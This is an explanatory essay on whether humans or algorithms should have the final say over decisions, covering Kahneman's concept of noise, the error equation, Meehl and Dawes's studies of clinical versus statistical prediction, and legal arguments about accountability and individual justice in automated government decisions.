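# Should humans have the final say over algorithmic decisions when human judgement is noisy?

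## What noise is and what it means to have the final say

Courts, hospitals, insurers and employers rely on people to judge cases one at a time, and two people who judge the same case often reach different answers. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein define noise as unwanted variability in judgements of the same case, between people or within one person over time. They use "algorithm" broadly to mean any fixed procedure that turns the facts of a case into a judgement, from a short checklist to a machine-learning model. Because a fixed procedure applies the same standard to everybody, noise has become a leading argument for giving algorithms more authority over decisions and people less.

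### The insurance audit

Kahneman became interested in noise while consulting for a large insurance company. The company wanted to know whether its underwriters, the specialists who set the price of a policy, all worked in the same way. Its staff wrote cases like those the underwriters saw every day. As Kahneman explained to the economist Tyler Cowen in *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018), these were for expensive policies that covered financial firms against fraud. About 50 underwriters read the same cases and put a dollar figure on each.

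Kahneman expressed the disagreement as a single number by imagining two underwriters picked at random and dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. He gave the economist Steve Levitt an example from the claims department, where adjusters decide how much to pay out. If a fair payout is $20,000, one adjuster might say $15,000 and another $25,000. The difference is $10,000, or 50% of the average.

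Kahneman asked the company's executives what figure they expected, and they said about 10%. The audit found roughly 50%. The reported figures vary. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book, gives a median difference of 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters, whereas Kahneman had told Cowen that the claims figure was about 58%. By any of these figures, the staff disagreed at least four times as much as the executives expected. The executives' guess was not unusual, since 828 senior executives from a range of industries gave a median guess of 10% when Kahneman and his co-authors asked them a similar question.

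The cost is harder to estimate. One executive put the yearly cost of noise in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars, counting both customers lost to high quotes and losses on underpriced contracts. Kahneman told Levitt that the company put the cost at probably more than a billion dollars a year. Both figures are the company's own estimates, and the gap between them suggests they are rough.

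In a noise audit like this one, several people independently judge the same cases so that an organisation can measure how much they disagree. A great practical advantage is that nobody needs to know the correct answer, as Kahneman pointed out to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. The underwriters' quotes for a policy are equally far apart whether the right premium is $100,000 or $150,000. That matters in insurance because underwriters never find out whether they set the right premium, as Kahneman remarked to Frueh in *Try to Design an Approach to Making a Judgment*. But an audit that doesn't use the correct answer can't detect an error that everyone shares. If every underwriter in the company had charged twice the proper price, the audit would not have revealed the problem.

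### Bias and the kinds of noise

Bias is error that leans in one direction on average, such as an error that the whole group shares. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, describes a stopwatch game that *Noise* uses to illustrate the difference between bias and noise. A player tries to time five laps of exactly ten seconds without looking at the watch. The laps will differ in length, and that scatter is noise. If they average eleven seconds, the extra second is bias.

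Discrimination can produce bias in this statistical sense, but the two are not the same. If every judge in a court gives longer sentences to defendants of one race, the court's sentences for that group are biased, and a noise audit will miss it because the judges agree. If only some of the judges do so, the discrimination also makes judges disagree with each other, which adds noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book's ideas to radiation oncology, makes the general point that a psychological bias adds to statistical bias when most people share it and to noise when it varies from person to person.

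Kahneman and his co-authors use "system noise" to mean the total amount of disagreement among people who are supposed to be interchangeable, and they break it down by source.

Level noise is the difference between people's average judgements. One oncologist may consistently draw a larger target area for radiation than a colleague, whatever the tumour. This is noise in the clinic's decisions, since a patient's treatment depends on which doctor is on duty, but it is also a bias of the individual doctor. Vasant Dhar, reviewing the book in the Los Angeles Review of Books, calls a parole judge's leniency a bias for this reason. Both terms are right as long as it is clear whether they describe one judge or the court.

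Pattern noise is the variation that remains after removing those average differences, and it arises because people respond differently to particular kinds of case. Dhar gives the example of a judge who is lenient in general but very severe towards repeat offenders, while a colleague reserves that severity for people who prey on the elderly. Even if the two judges are equally harsh overall, they would give the same repeat offender quite different sentences.

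Some pattern noise is stable, as in the case of those two judges, and some comes and goes. Occasion noise is the passing kind, in which one person judges the same case differently at different times because of mood, fatigue, the weather or some other irrelevant circumstance. An article in The Conversation gives the case of a fingerprint analyst who declares a print a match on one day and inconclusive on another, with nothing but the print to go on both times. (If the analyst had changed her mind after hearing about the ballistics evidence, Kahneman would call that bias.)

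System noise squared equals level noise squared plus pattern noise squared, and pattern noise squared divides in the same way into its stable and occasional parts. According to the book, pattern noise is usually larger than level noise, and its stable part is larger than its occasional part. If that is right, bad moods and late afternoons cause less noise than lasting differences in how people weigh the facts, and noise is harder to remove. A court can identify a judge who is severe in all kinds of cases by comparing judges' average sentences, but it has to compare many judgements of many cases to find that a judge is severe only about burglary.

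### The error equation

Bias and noise both make judgements less accurate, and a short formula, the error equation, gives the contribution of each:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors. Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. If two people who should each serve five years get three and seven, the average sentence is right but both sentences are wrong. Squaring also makes large errors count for much more than small ones, and it treats a price that is 20 too high and one that is 20 too low as equally bad. An insurer might reasonably dispute that last assumption, but it is a sensible place to start.

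Suppose that five underwriters quote for a policy whose correct price is 100.

| Quote | Error (quote minus 100) | Error squared | Distance from the average quote (110) | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −20 | 400 | −30 | 900 |
| 95 | −5 | 25 | −15 | 225 |
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 125 | 25 | 625 | 15 | 225 |
| 140 | 40 | 1,600 | 30 | 900 |
| **Average** | **10** | **550** | **0** | **450** |

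The bias is the average error, 10, and its square is 100. Noise squared, the average squared distance from the group's average, is 450. They add up to 550, which is also the average of the squared errors. This equality always holds because each error is the bias plus that underwriter's distance from the group's average. Squaring that sum gives the bias squared, the distance squared, and twice the product of the two. The distances above and below the average cancel, so the products average to zero across the group, leaving the bias squared plus the noise squared.

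On Kahneman's measure, a typical pair of the invented underwriters differs by about 26%, roughly half the difference found in the insurance audit of real underwriters. Even so, noise accounts for more than four fifths of the invented underwriters' error.

If a rule that always quotes 110 replaced all five underwriters, it would keep their bias but remove their noise, and the mean squared error would fall from 550 to 100. A rule that always quotes 125 is just as consistent, but its error is 625, worse than the underwriters'. A rule breaks even with them when its quote is about 23.5 from the correct price, the square root of 550. It can therefore be more than twice as biased as the underwriters and still beat them, which is why noise gives advocates of algorithms such a strong argument. But consistency helps only if the rule is not too biased, and a noise audit cannot establish that, since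 even the rule that always quotes 125 would get a perfect score.

People can also get rid of noise without an algorithm. Kahneman told Cowen that averaging 12 underwriters' assessments of the same risk would eliminate the noise and leave the bias. If their errors are independent, noise squared in the example above would fall from 450 to 37.5, so he was nearly right. The obstacle is having to pay 12 people to do one person's job.

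The example so far concerns a single policy, but a rule is applied to many. If two firms of the same size have correct premiums of 60 and 140, a rule based only on size might quote 100 for both. The rule has no noise and its average error is zero, but each quote is wrong by 40, so its mean squared error is 1,600. An underwriter who could see what distinguished the two firms, and who priced each with the bias and noise of the group in the table, would have a mean squared error of 550. Private information, meaning facts about a case that a person can see and the algorithm cannot, can therefore reduce overall error even when the person's judgement is quite noisy. We need evidence beyond the equation to tell whether people in practice use such facts well enough to make up for the noise.

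The equation also needs a correct answer to measure errors against, and only some judgements have one. A predictive judgement, such as whether a defendant will turn up in court, can in principle be checked against the outcome. An evaluative judgement, such as how long a prison sentence should be, concerns what is fitting or deserved. No later event can verify it, so some critics deny that the equation applies to such judgements.

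### Who settles a disagreement

Sunstein (2022) writes in *Governing by Algorithm?* that algorithms eliminate noise, though *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* disputes this for machine learning. Even if he is right, an organisation that adopts an algorithm has to decide who has the authority to settle a case when a person thinks the algorithm's answer is wrong. Whoever has that authority has the final say. The reviewer is the person who can accept the algorithm's recommendation or depart from it, and an override is a departure in a particular case. There are five main ways to arrange who has the final say.

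| Arrangement | What happens in an ordinary case | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | The algorithm's answer takes effect, and nobody reviews it | The algorithm |
| Automation with appeal | The algorithm's answer takes effect unless the person it affects challenges it | A human if there is an appeal, otherwise the algorithm |
| Algorithm decides with exceptions | The algorithm's answer takes effect unless the reviewer finds a fact that the organisation has named as grounds for an exception | The reviewer within those exceptions, the algorithm everywhere else |
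| Human decides with advice | The reviewer sees the algorithm's recommendation and then decides | The reviewer |
| Human alone | A person judges the case without an algorithm | The person, since there is no algorithm to disagree with |

An example that Kahneman gave to MIT Sloan shows how much the choice of arrangement matters. A bank's algorithm approves a loan, and an employee notices that the borrower has a past arrest for fraud. Under full automation, the bank makes the loan. It also makes the loan under automation with appeal, because only borrowers can appeal and they have no reason to contest a mistake in their favour. If the bank allows exceptions and has listed fraud among them, the employee can stop the loan. An employee who merely takes advice from the algorithm can stop it too, but can also reject other applicants for irrelevant reasons, such as a weak handshake.

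Kahneman preferred the version with exceptions. He thought that people could supply useful impressions but were poor at combining information reliably, and that their main role beside a machine should be as a fail-safe in emergencies. He also said that people and machines could work together "provided that machines have the last word", which is consistent with letting the employee have the last word on a blocked loan if such exceptions are few and narrow. He made a similar distinction for judges when he spoke to Frueh. He said that a critical fact that is a "deal-breaker" should be able to change the decision, but that people tend to give the wrong weight to the many lesser details about which they only have intuitions, which introduces noise.

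Real procedures do not always fit into one row. In *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, Massey, who studies people's reluctance to use algorithms, described graduate admissions to Knowledge at Wharton. A school ranks its applicants, draws a line, and then makes exceptions and moves people around. If staff may move an applicant only for reasons the school has laid down, the ranking decides with exceptions. If they may move anyone they like, the ranking is advice, even if they rarely depart from it. The final say is a matter of authority, so a reviewer who accepts 99 recommendations out of 100 may still hold it in every case.

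The table leaves out another kind of authority. In each of the first four arrangements, somebody has chosen what the algorithm predicts, which facts it considers and how high a score has to be before a bank refuses a loan or a court detains a defendant. A legislature or a board of directors can make all of those choices without seeing a single case.

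## The case for letting the algorithm decide

Kahneman said in 2018 that people and machines could work together "provided that machines have the last word". According to Relihan, in *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, he argued at a conference in New York that an organisation's predictions become less accurate if it lets people override its algorithm. He thought that people "override too often" and that they do so on impressions that are biased, inaccurate and noisy. He made an exception for cases like that of a bank employee who stops a loan because of an old fraud arrest, but said that these were rare.

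Kahneman thought that a formula is better than a person at turning the facts of a case into a prediction, and that people who are free to overrule a good formula will make its predictions worse. Most of the evidence for his position comes from about a century of studies comparing formulas with people.

### Clinicians against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* collected early comparisons between specialists' predictions and those of mechanical rules, his term for algorithms. He used "clinical prediction" to mean a specialist weighing the facts informally, or "in the head", as Grove and Meehl later put it. He was mainly interested in rules that use past frequencies, like an insurer's tables of life expectancy.

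As Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Meehl compared clinicians with formulas only when both had the same information and the question, such as whether a prisoner would break parole, had a short list of possible answers. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

In an early test of a simple algorithm, the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s to score prisoners on 21 facts, including their age, type of offence and whether they had ever held a job. Each prisoner got one point for every favourable fact. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, only one committed another crime, whereas 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points did.

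Burgess also compared his rule with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. Predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 86% of the time for the rule, and 85% and 80% for the two psychiatrists. Predictions of a violation were right 51% of the time for the rule, and 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The rule did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction. It also made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

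Meehl discussed a dozen other studies and found that formulas were seldom worse than clinicians and often much better. Recht argues that this is less surprising than it looks, because the contests score predictions by their average success. Suppose that 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will break parole. The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, counts a violation as 1 and no violation as 0, and squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who has only the records gets the best possible score by giving every prisoner a 30% chance of breaking parole, which produces an average squared error of 0.21.

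Suppose 30% of the men will commit a violation, and a psychiatrist forecasts a 20% chance for half of them and 40% for the rest, at random. Her forecasts are right on average, but their average squared error is 0.22, compared with 0.21 if she gave every man 30%. The extra 0.01 is the noise term of the error equation, the square of the 10 points by which each forecast misses 30%. A rule that uses the violation rate from enough similar past cases removes this noise because it gives every man the same forecast of about 30%.

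The psychiatrist could still be more accurate than the formula if she knew something missing from the records. In Meehl's example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. A formula that uses only his past habits still gives a 90% chance that he will go, while anybody who has seen the leg would put it near zero. A broken-leg case is one in which a rare, decisive fact makes the formula's prediction plainly wrong. Kahneman's borrower with the fraud arrest is another example.

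Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice facts that make a case special, and in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, he denied that he wanted to do away with clinicians. But he proposed to record how often they are right when they say a case is different, and to ignore them if the formula has a better record. In this sense, he wrote at the end of his 1954 book, "always the actuary will have the final word".

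Meehl was more open to overrides than Kahneman, since he thought measurement should settle whether they help. Measurement is needed because most reasons for an override are harder to interpret than a broken leg. Everyone agrees that someone with a leg in plaster is unlikely to go to the cinema, but a parole officer who distrusts a prisoner's manner may be just as sure that she has found a decisive fact.

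### A model of the judge

Burgess could build his rule because he knew what had happened to men on parole. Many organisations have no such records. A psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, for instance, only occasionally learns what became of a caller. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested a way to improve judgements without any information about outcomes, by replacing the judge with a formula that imitates the judge.

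Goldberg used data that Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had read 861 psychiatric patients' scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that gave 11 scores per patient, and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed about half of the patients as psychotic and the rest as neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. The resulting weighted sum of scores is called a model of the judge. Goldberg did not use the diagnoses to build it.

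He then measured how well the ratings and the models' predictions correlated with the diagnoses. A correlation of 0 means a prediction doesn't help tell the two groups apart, and higher values mean it is more accurate. The typical psychologist scored 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. The difference was small but consistent, with 25 of the 29 models doing better than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, the models still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

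It seems odd that an imitation should outperform the original. The explanation comes from the lens model equation, which Kenneth Hammond and two colleagues introduced in 1964 and Ledyard Tucker rewrote in this form:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **r** is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the actual outcomes.
- **Re** is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the recorded facts for predicting them. It measures how predictable the outcomes are.
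- **Rs** is the correlation between the judgements and the best weighted sum of the same facts for predicting the judgements. It measures how consistently the judge follows a fixed set of weights.
- **G** is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums. It measures how well the judge's weights do the job of the right ones.
- **C** is the correlation between the part of the outcomes and the part of the judgements that the weighted sums fail to explain. It is positive if the judge has valid knowledge that the sums omit, such as private information or an insight into how two facts interact.

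A model of the judge applies the judge's weights the same way every time, so its Rs is 1. This makes the last square root zero, which removes everything after the plus sign and leaves G·Re as the model's accuracy.

Suppose a judge's weights are nearly right (G = 0.9), the cases are fairly predictable (Re = 0.6), and the judge is moderately consistent (Rs = 0.7) but knows nothing useful beyond the weighted sum (C = 0). The judge's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378. A model that applies the judge's own weights consistently scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and a formula with the best possible weights would score 0.6. The judge therefore loses 0.06 from imperfect weights and 0.162 from applying them inconsistently.

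To match the model, the judge has to make up that 0.162 with knowledge that the model omits. The two square roots, 0.8 and about 0.714, multiply to about 0.571, so C has to be 0.162 divided by 0.571, or about 0.28. This means the judge's departures from her usual weights have to correlate at about 0.28 with whatever the best weighted sum fails to predict. If she departs from them because she is tired, C will be close to zero.

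Goldberg's psychologists had some of this knowledge. Averaged across the group, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. Given the other three values, they needed a C of about 0.13 to match their models, so their departures from their usual weights contained some valid insight but too little to offset the noise.

The consistency of 0.7 in the worked example is fair to human judges. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, describe a study in which 16 insurance managers judged 200 profiles for hiring, with consistency ranging from 0.45 to 0.70. They use 1 − Rs², the share of variation in judgements that the weighted sum does not explain, as an estimate of occasion noise. At Rs = 0.7, that is just over half of the variation. It is only an estimate, because a judge who responds sensibly to information missing from the weighted sum will also score as inconsistent.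 C distinguishes such responses from noise.

A model of a judge copies any error the judge applies equally to every case. If a judge sets every premium 20% too high, the model will too, and correlation won't reveal the mistake because the judge's r can still be perfect. The model also copies bad weights. If a manager marks down applicants from a particular neighbourhood, the manager's model will do so every time.

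Goldberg also found that people's combined ratings could be more accurate than their models. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings scored 0.35, compared with 0.31 for the typical model and 0.33 for a model of that average. As with Kahneman's 12 underwriters, averaging removed most of the noise but required everyone to judge every case. It also kept some of the valid knowledge that the models lost.

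### Choosing the facts and adding them up

A model may work by preserving the judge's expert sense of how much each fact matters, which would explain Goldberg's results. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes how Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this idea with formulas that gave the facts random weights. They put all the facts on a common scale and made sure that each one counted in the right direction, so that a better exam score always helped an applicant, and built 10,000 such formulas for each of five prediction tasks. The table gives the average correlation with the true outcome.

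| What people predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Statistically fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
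| Oregon teachers' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses by a fixed formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

The random formulas did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights beat both in every task, so there was no reason to keep the experts' weights. Equal weights also beat statistically fitted ones in three of the four tasks where the two could be compared. Dawes explains that fitted weights are unstable in small samples and may need 15 or 20 cases per fact before they do better than equal ones.

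The figures for teachers' ratings at Oregon are the weakest evidence in the table, even though they look the worst for human judgement. The judge there was the admissions committee, and Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate its score of 0.19. The committee had also admitted all of them. If it gave most of them high marks, there was little variation in its ratings to correlate with anything.

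Experts had chosen the facts that went into all these formulas, and they knew whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes concluded that people are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors recorded various features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula that used the features they had recorded did predict survival.

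This fits the narrow kind of exception Kahneman allowed, since an employee who reports a borrower's fraud arrest supplies a fact and leaves the calculation to the formula.

Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that models of judges outperform the judges themselves. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, compared with 72% for the models of them. Goldberg reanalysed the data after adjusting for the lopsided distribution of some of the financial ratios, and found that 72% of the models beat the officers they were modelled on. Dawes added that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly. That comparison is a little unfair to the loan officers, because Dawes could choose the most successful ratio after seeing the results.

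Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis scored 0.44 on the 861 patients, while the best of the 29 psychologists scored 0.39. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor nevertheless stopped using the formula because it made obvious errors. Even if the hospital was right about each error, dropping the formula may have made its diagnoses less accurate overall. It could have kept the formula and let staff correct only the obvious errors, but they would have needed to recognise those errors reliably.

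### How large the advantage is

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. According to Recht, the mechanical method was clearly better in 46% of the 136 predictions covered, by roughly five percentage points or more, while the two methods were about equal in 48% and the clinicians were clearly better in less than 6%. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006) reached a similar result from 56 years of research on mental health practitioners. In the 48 comparisons from its most stringent group of studies, statistical methods did better in 52%, clinicians did better in 10%, and the rest were close.

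The most common result in the 2000 review was therefore a tie. Supporters of formulas can count a tie as a win because a formula costs less than a professional's time. Goldberg made the same argument for models of judges. Someone who thinks people are owed a human decision will count a tie as a win for the professional.

Even when formulas predict better than people, they often predict poorly. One formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with students' later ratings, compared with 0.2 for an admissions committee's. A university dean told Dawes that this was no reason to prefer the formula, because "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation and the committee for 4%. He saw no reason to assume that anyone could predict the other 84%. Sunstein makes a similar point in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms*, the text of a 2023 lecture,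 on the Blog of the APA. His main example is an algorithm, built by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, that did much better than judges at predicting which defendants would miss court or reoffend. But he adds that superior algorithms are usually "not spectacularly superior", and that they don't reveal what will happen in an individual case.

A more serious limitation of the contests is that they compare a formula alone with a person alone. Kahneman was objecting to a different arrangement, in which a person sees the formula's answer and can reject it. A clinician who is worse than the formula over a thousand cases could still improve its results by overruling it only in the five where she has spotted a broken leg. The contests are strong evidence that formulas combine facts better than people do, but they can't show that people override formulas too often, and Relihan's account of Kahneman's talk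 gives no figures for that.

### Equal treatment

Another of Sunstein's arguments for algorithms doesn't depend on who predicts better. *Using Algorithms in Governance* compares claiming disability benefits to entering a lottery, if different judges would decide the same claim differently. An asylum seeker's future may likewise depend largely on who hears the case. An algorithm would remove that element of luck. Sunstein writes in "Governing by Algorithm?" that removing noise reduces both errors and unequal treatment.

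The argument from equal treatment covers cases that the argument from accuracy can't. Suppose two officials receive similar claims, and one grants 70% while the other grants 30%. A claimant who is assigned to the stricter official has a grievance even if nobody can say what the right rate is. The same is true of evaluative judgements such as prison sentences.

Noise is also a reason to restrict overrides. If two officials can overrule an algorithm whenever they like, a claimant's result again depends on which of them opens the file. An exception for a specific fact, such as a fraud arrest, causes less inconsistency because the officials are more likely to apply it in the same way.

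But equal treatment isn't enough to justify an algorithm. If ten people have identical, valid claims and a lottery sends half of them to a lenient official, five get their money. An algorithm that wrongly refuses all ten treats them equally but leaves five of them worse off. An algorithm also guarantees equal treatment only for claimants whose recorded facts are the same, and those claimants may still differ in ways that an interviewer would notice at once.

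Besides consistency, Sunstein thinks an agency should consider whether an algorithm would reduce the cost of errors and the cost of making decisions. He also separates algorithms that advise officials from those that decide, and acknowledges that letting them decide is more controversial. His position is more conditional than Kahneman's remark about the last word.

### Biased algorithms and poor data

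Supporters of this position concede that an algorithm can be consistent but badly wrong. Sunstein writes in "Governing by Algorithm?" that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination in two ways, through the facts they use and through what they predict. A bank's formula might use past salaries that were lower for women because employers discriminated against them. The choice of prediction can be harder to correct. Suppose a court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its algorithm predicts who will be arrested. If the police arrest people of one race more readily for the same conduct, the algorithm will exaggerate the danger those people pose even if it predicts arrests perfectly.

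*Noise* contains similar admissions, and *Noisy Decision-Making, Bias, and Algorithms*, a blog post about the book, quotes several of them at length. Kahneman and his co-authors accept that algorithms may make "stupid mistakes that a human would never make", that poor design or inadequate data may bias them, and that some noise may be unavoidable if each case is to be considered individually. According to the post, their answer to a biased algorithm is to improve it. That is reasonable if somebody has noticed the bias and can correct it, since a single change then corrects every later case. Until then, the same mistake affects everyone the algorithm judges.

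*The Misuse of Algorithms in Society* (Mills, 2023), a reply to Sunstein, accepts most of Sunstein's theoretical position but argues that organisations will misuse algorithms if they neglect empirical and technical problems. Recht lists several such problems. A formula may use too few facts to be accurate, or so many that a stable pattern is hard to find. Records about people are also full of gaps, and formulas go out of date as the population changes. Technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this last reason, but Recht notes that medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years.

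Some knowledge never reaches the data. In his 2023 lecture, Sunstein concedes that algorithms may lack local knowledge, including what is happening on the ground, and that some people might do better in those cases. Algorithms may also fail to anticipate a shock such as a pandemic, although people usually fail at that too. A supporter of Meehl's test would still want to see how often people who claim to have private information turn out to be right.

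## The case for a human final say

Suppose a benefits agency's algorithm stops a woman's payments because she missed the deadline for returning a form. She was in hospital that day, but the agency's records don't show it. Her hospital stay looks like a broken-leg case, a decisive fact missing from the algorithm's data, so even Kahneman might let an official reinstate her payments. Many lawyers and philosophers would go further and give a human the final say over claims like hers even if the algorithm is usually right.

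Defenders of a human final say give four main reasons, often without distinguishing them: somebody must answer for the decision, a rule fixed in advance can't do justice to every individual, officials can learn facts that never enter the data, and the person affected deserves a hearing from someone who can respond. The distinction matters because an explanation or an appeal may address one reason but not another.

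Some governments already require humans to make certain decisions. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. Canada's rules for federal agencies require a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is high, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021).

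In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examines the possible justifications for such a right and rejects them all. He points out that people already choose an algorithm's data and what it predicts, so almost every automated decision involves humans. A right to a human decision adds something only if it means that a human judges the case after the algorithm has classified the person.

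### Someone to answer for the decision

The accountability argument starts from the premise that officials may hold power over people only if they can explain how they use it, answer questions about it and face a penalty for abusing it. Nobody can cross-examine an algorithm about its motives or dismiss it for misconduct, so a human has to be answerable. Many people conclude that a human must also make the decision.

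Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes two protections in American law that automation weakens. When an agency makes a general rule, it usually has to let the public comment. When it applies a rule to one person, it has to notify her and give her a chance to reply. Programmers often change a rule while translating it into code, even if they don't mean to, and the public never gets to debate the new version. The software then applies it to people who may not learn why they lost their benefits.

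In Colorado, for example, a benefits system used more than 900 rules that had never gone through public consultation. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that the system ended the public health insurance of breast cancer patients by applying income and asset limits that no law authorised. It also denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, in breach of Colorado law.

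A hearing may not uncover such mistakes. According to Citron, some systems keep no record of the facts and rules behind a decision, and hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. An expert witness could explain the software, but American courts weigh the cost of an extra procedure against its benefit. Deciphering a system is expensive and most of the benefit goes to other claimants, so a court that considers one claim at a time is likely to refuse the request for an expert.

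Calo and Citron go further, arguing that legislatures give power to agencies because agencies have expertise and can adapt to circumstances, so an agency that surrenders both to software undermines the case for its own authority. Their main example is Arkansas, which in 2016 stopped sending nurses to assess how much help disabled people needed at home and used an algorithm instead. The algorithm cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Some severely disabled people spent hours without access to food, medicine or a toilet. Officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked, and a federal court stopped them from using it.

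These cases are damning, but they don't show that a human has to decide every claim. An official who understood the Arkansas system and had the power to suspend it could have protected everyone it harmed, while a nurse with the final say over one patient could have protected only that patient. Citron's remedies include closer official scrutiny of automated systems and more openness about their rules. She and Calo want agencies to adopt technology where it strengthens their expertise.

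Huq also doubts that human officials give reasons as reliably as this argument assumes. Police officers typically give no explicit justification when they stop people in the street, and neither does the US Supreme Court when it turns away appeals. An algorithm's designers have to choose its purpose and data, so there are reasons behind its decisions, even though people supplied them long before the case arose.

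Those earlier reasons justify a policy, but they wouldn't help the woman in hospital very much. She needs to know which rule the agency applied to her and which facts it used, or she won't realise that her hospital stay is missing. *The Right to Explanation* defends a right to this kind of information because people need it for "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to represent their interests to decision-makers and adapt their behaviour to the rules. One of its examples is a computer model that Washington, D.C. used in deciding which teachers to fire, and whose scores nobody the teachers asked could explain. The same argument applies to a secretive human bureaucracy, so it supports a right to an explanation whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision.

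It is harder to penalise anyone for a bad decision when no human made it. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) repeats a warning from three other scholars that companies could use robots as "liability shields", blaming a machine that cannot suffer punishment. But putting a human at the end of the process can also protect the people who built it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for software to draft rulings on unemployment benefits, which a human referee would sign or revise. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee with five minutes is formally responsible for the ruling, but may be blamed for a system that somebody else chose.

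Accountability therefore requires named people who can explain, correct and withdraw the algorithm, and who face consequences if they fail to. It doesn't require them to decide the woman's claim themselves.

### Treating people as individuals

A more demanding argument, from individual justice, rests on the premises that people are sometimes entitled to be assessed on their own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them, and that algorithms can only generalise. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, concludes that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this kind of justice.

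*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) traces the idea of individual justice to Aristotle, who said that like cases deserve like treatment but also thought that human behaviour does not fit neatly under general laws. German lawyers call this *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) similarly objects that predictive algorithms get their authority from patterns in a population, while the law is committed to judging the individual.

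The strongest form of this argument holds even when no data are missing. An agency might accept hospital treatment as an excuse for a late form. One claimant spends three weeks in intensive care, another has a ten-minute appointment on the morning of the deadline, and a third is healthy but is sitting with a dying child. The rule excuses the first two and refuses the third. The agency can add dying relatives to the list, but eventually someone will have a reason that nobody thought to include. Even a complete record of what happened to her wouldn't settle whether her reason was good enough.

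One reply is that judges may not be giving people individual justice. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees, each a short series of questions about a few facts, can accurately model judges' bail decisions. This resembles Goldberg's finding that a weighted sum could imitate a psychologist. If a judge considers only a handful of facts about each defendant, an algorithm that considers fifty may treat defendants more as individuals than the judge does.

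But a model can match a judge in nearly every case and still miss the few that matter most to Binns, in which the judge responded to something unusual. The bail models show that judges' ordinary decisions are less individual than the judges might think, but not how judges treat a defendant whose circumstances are unusual.

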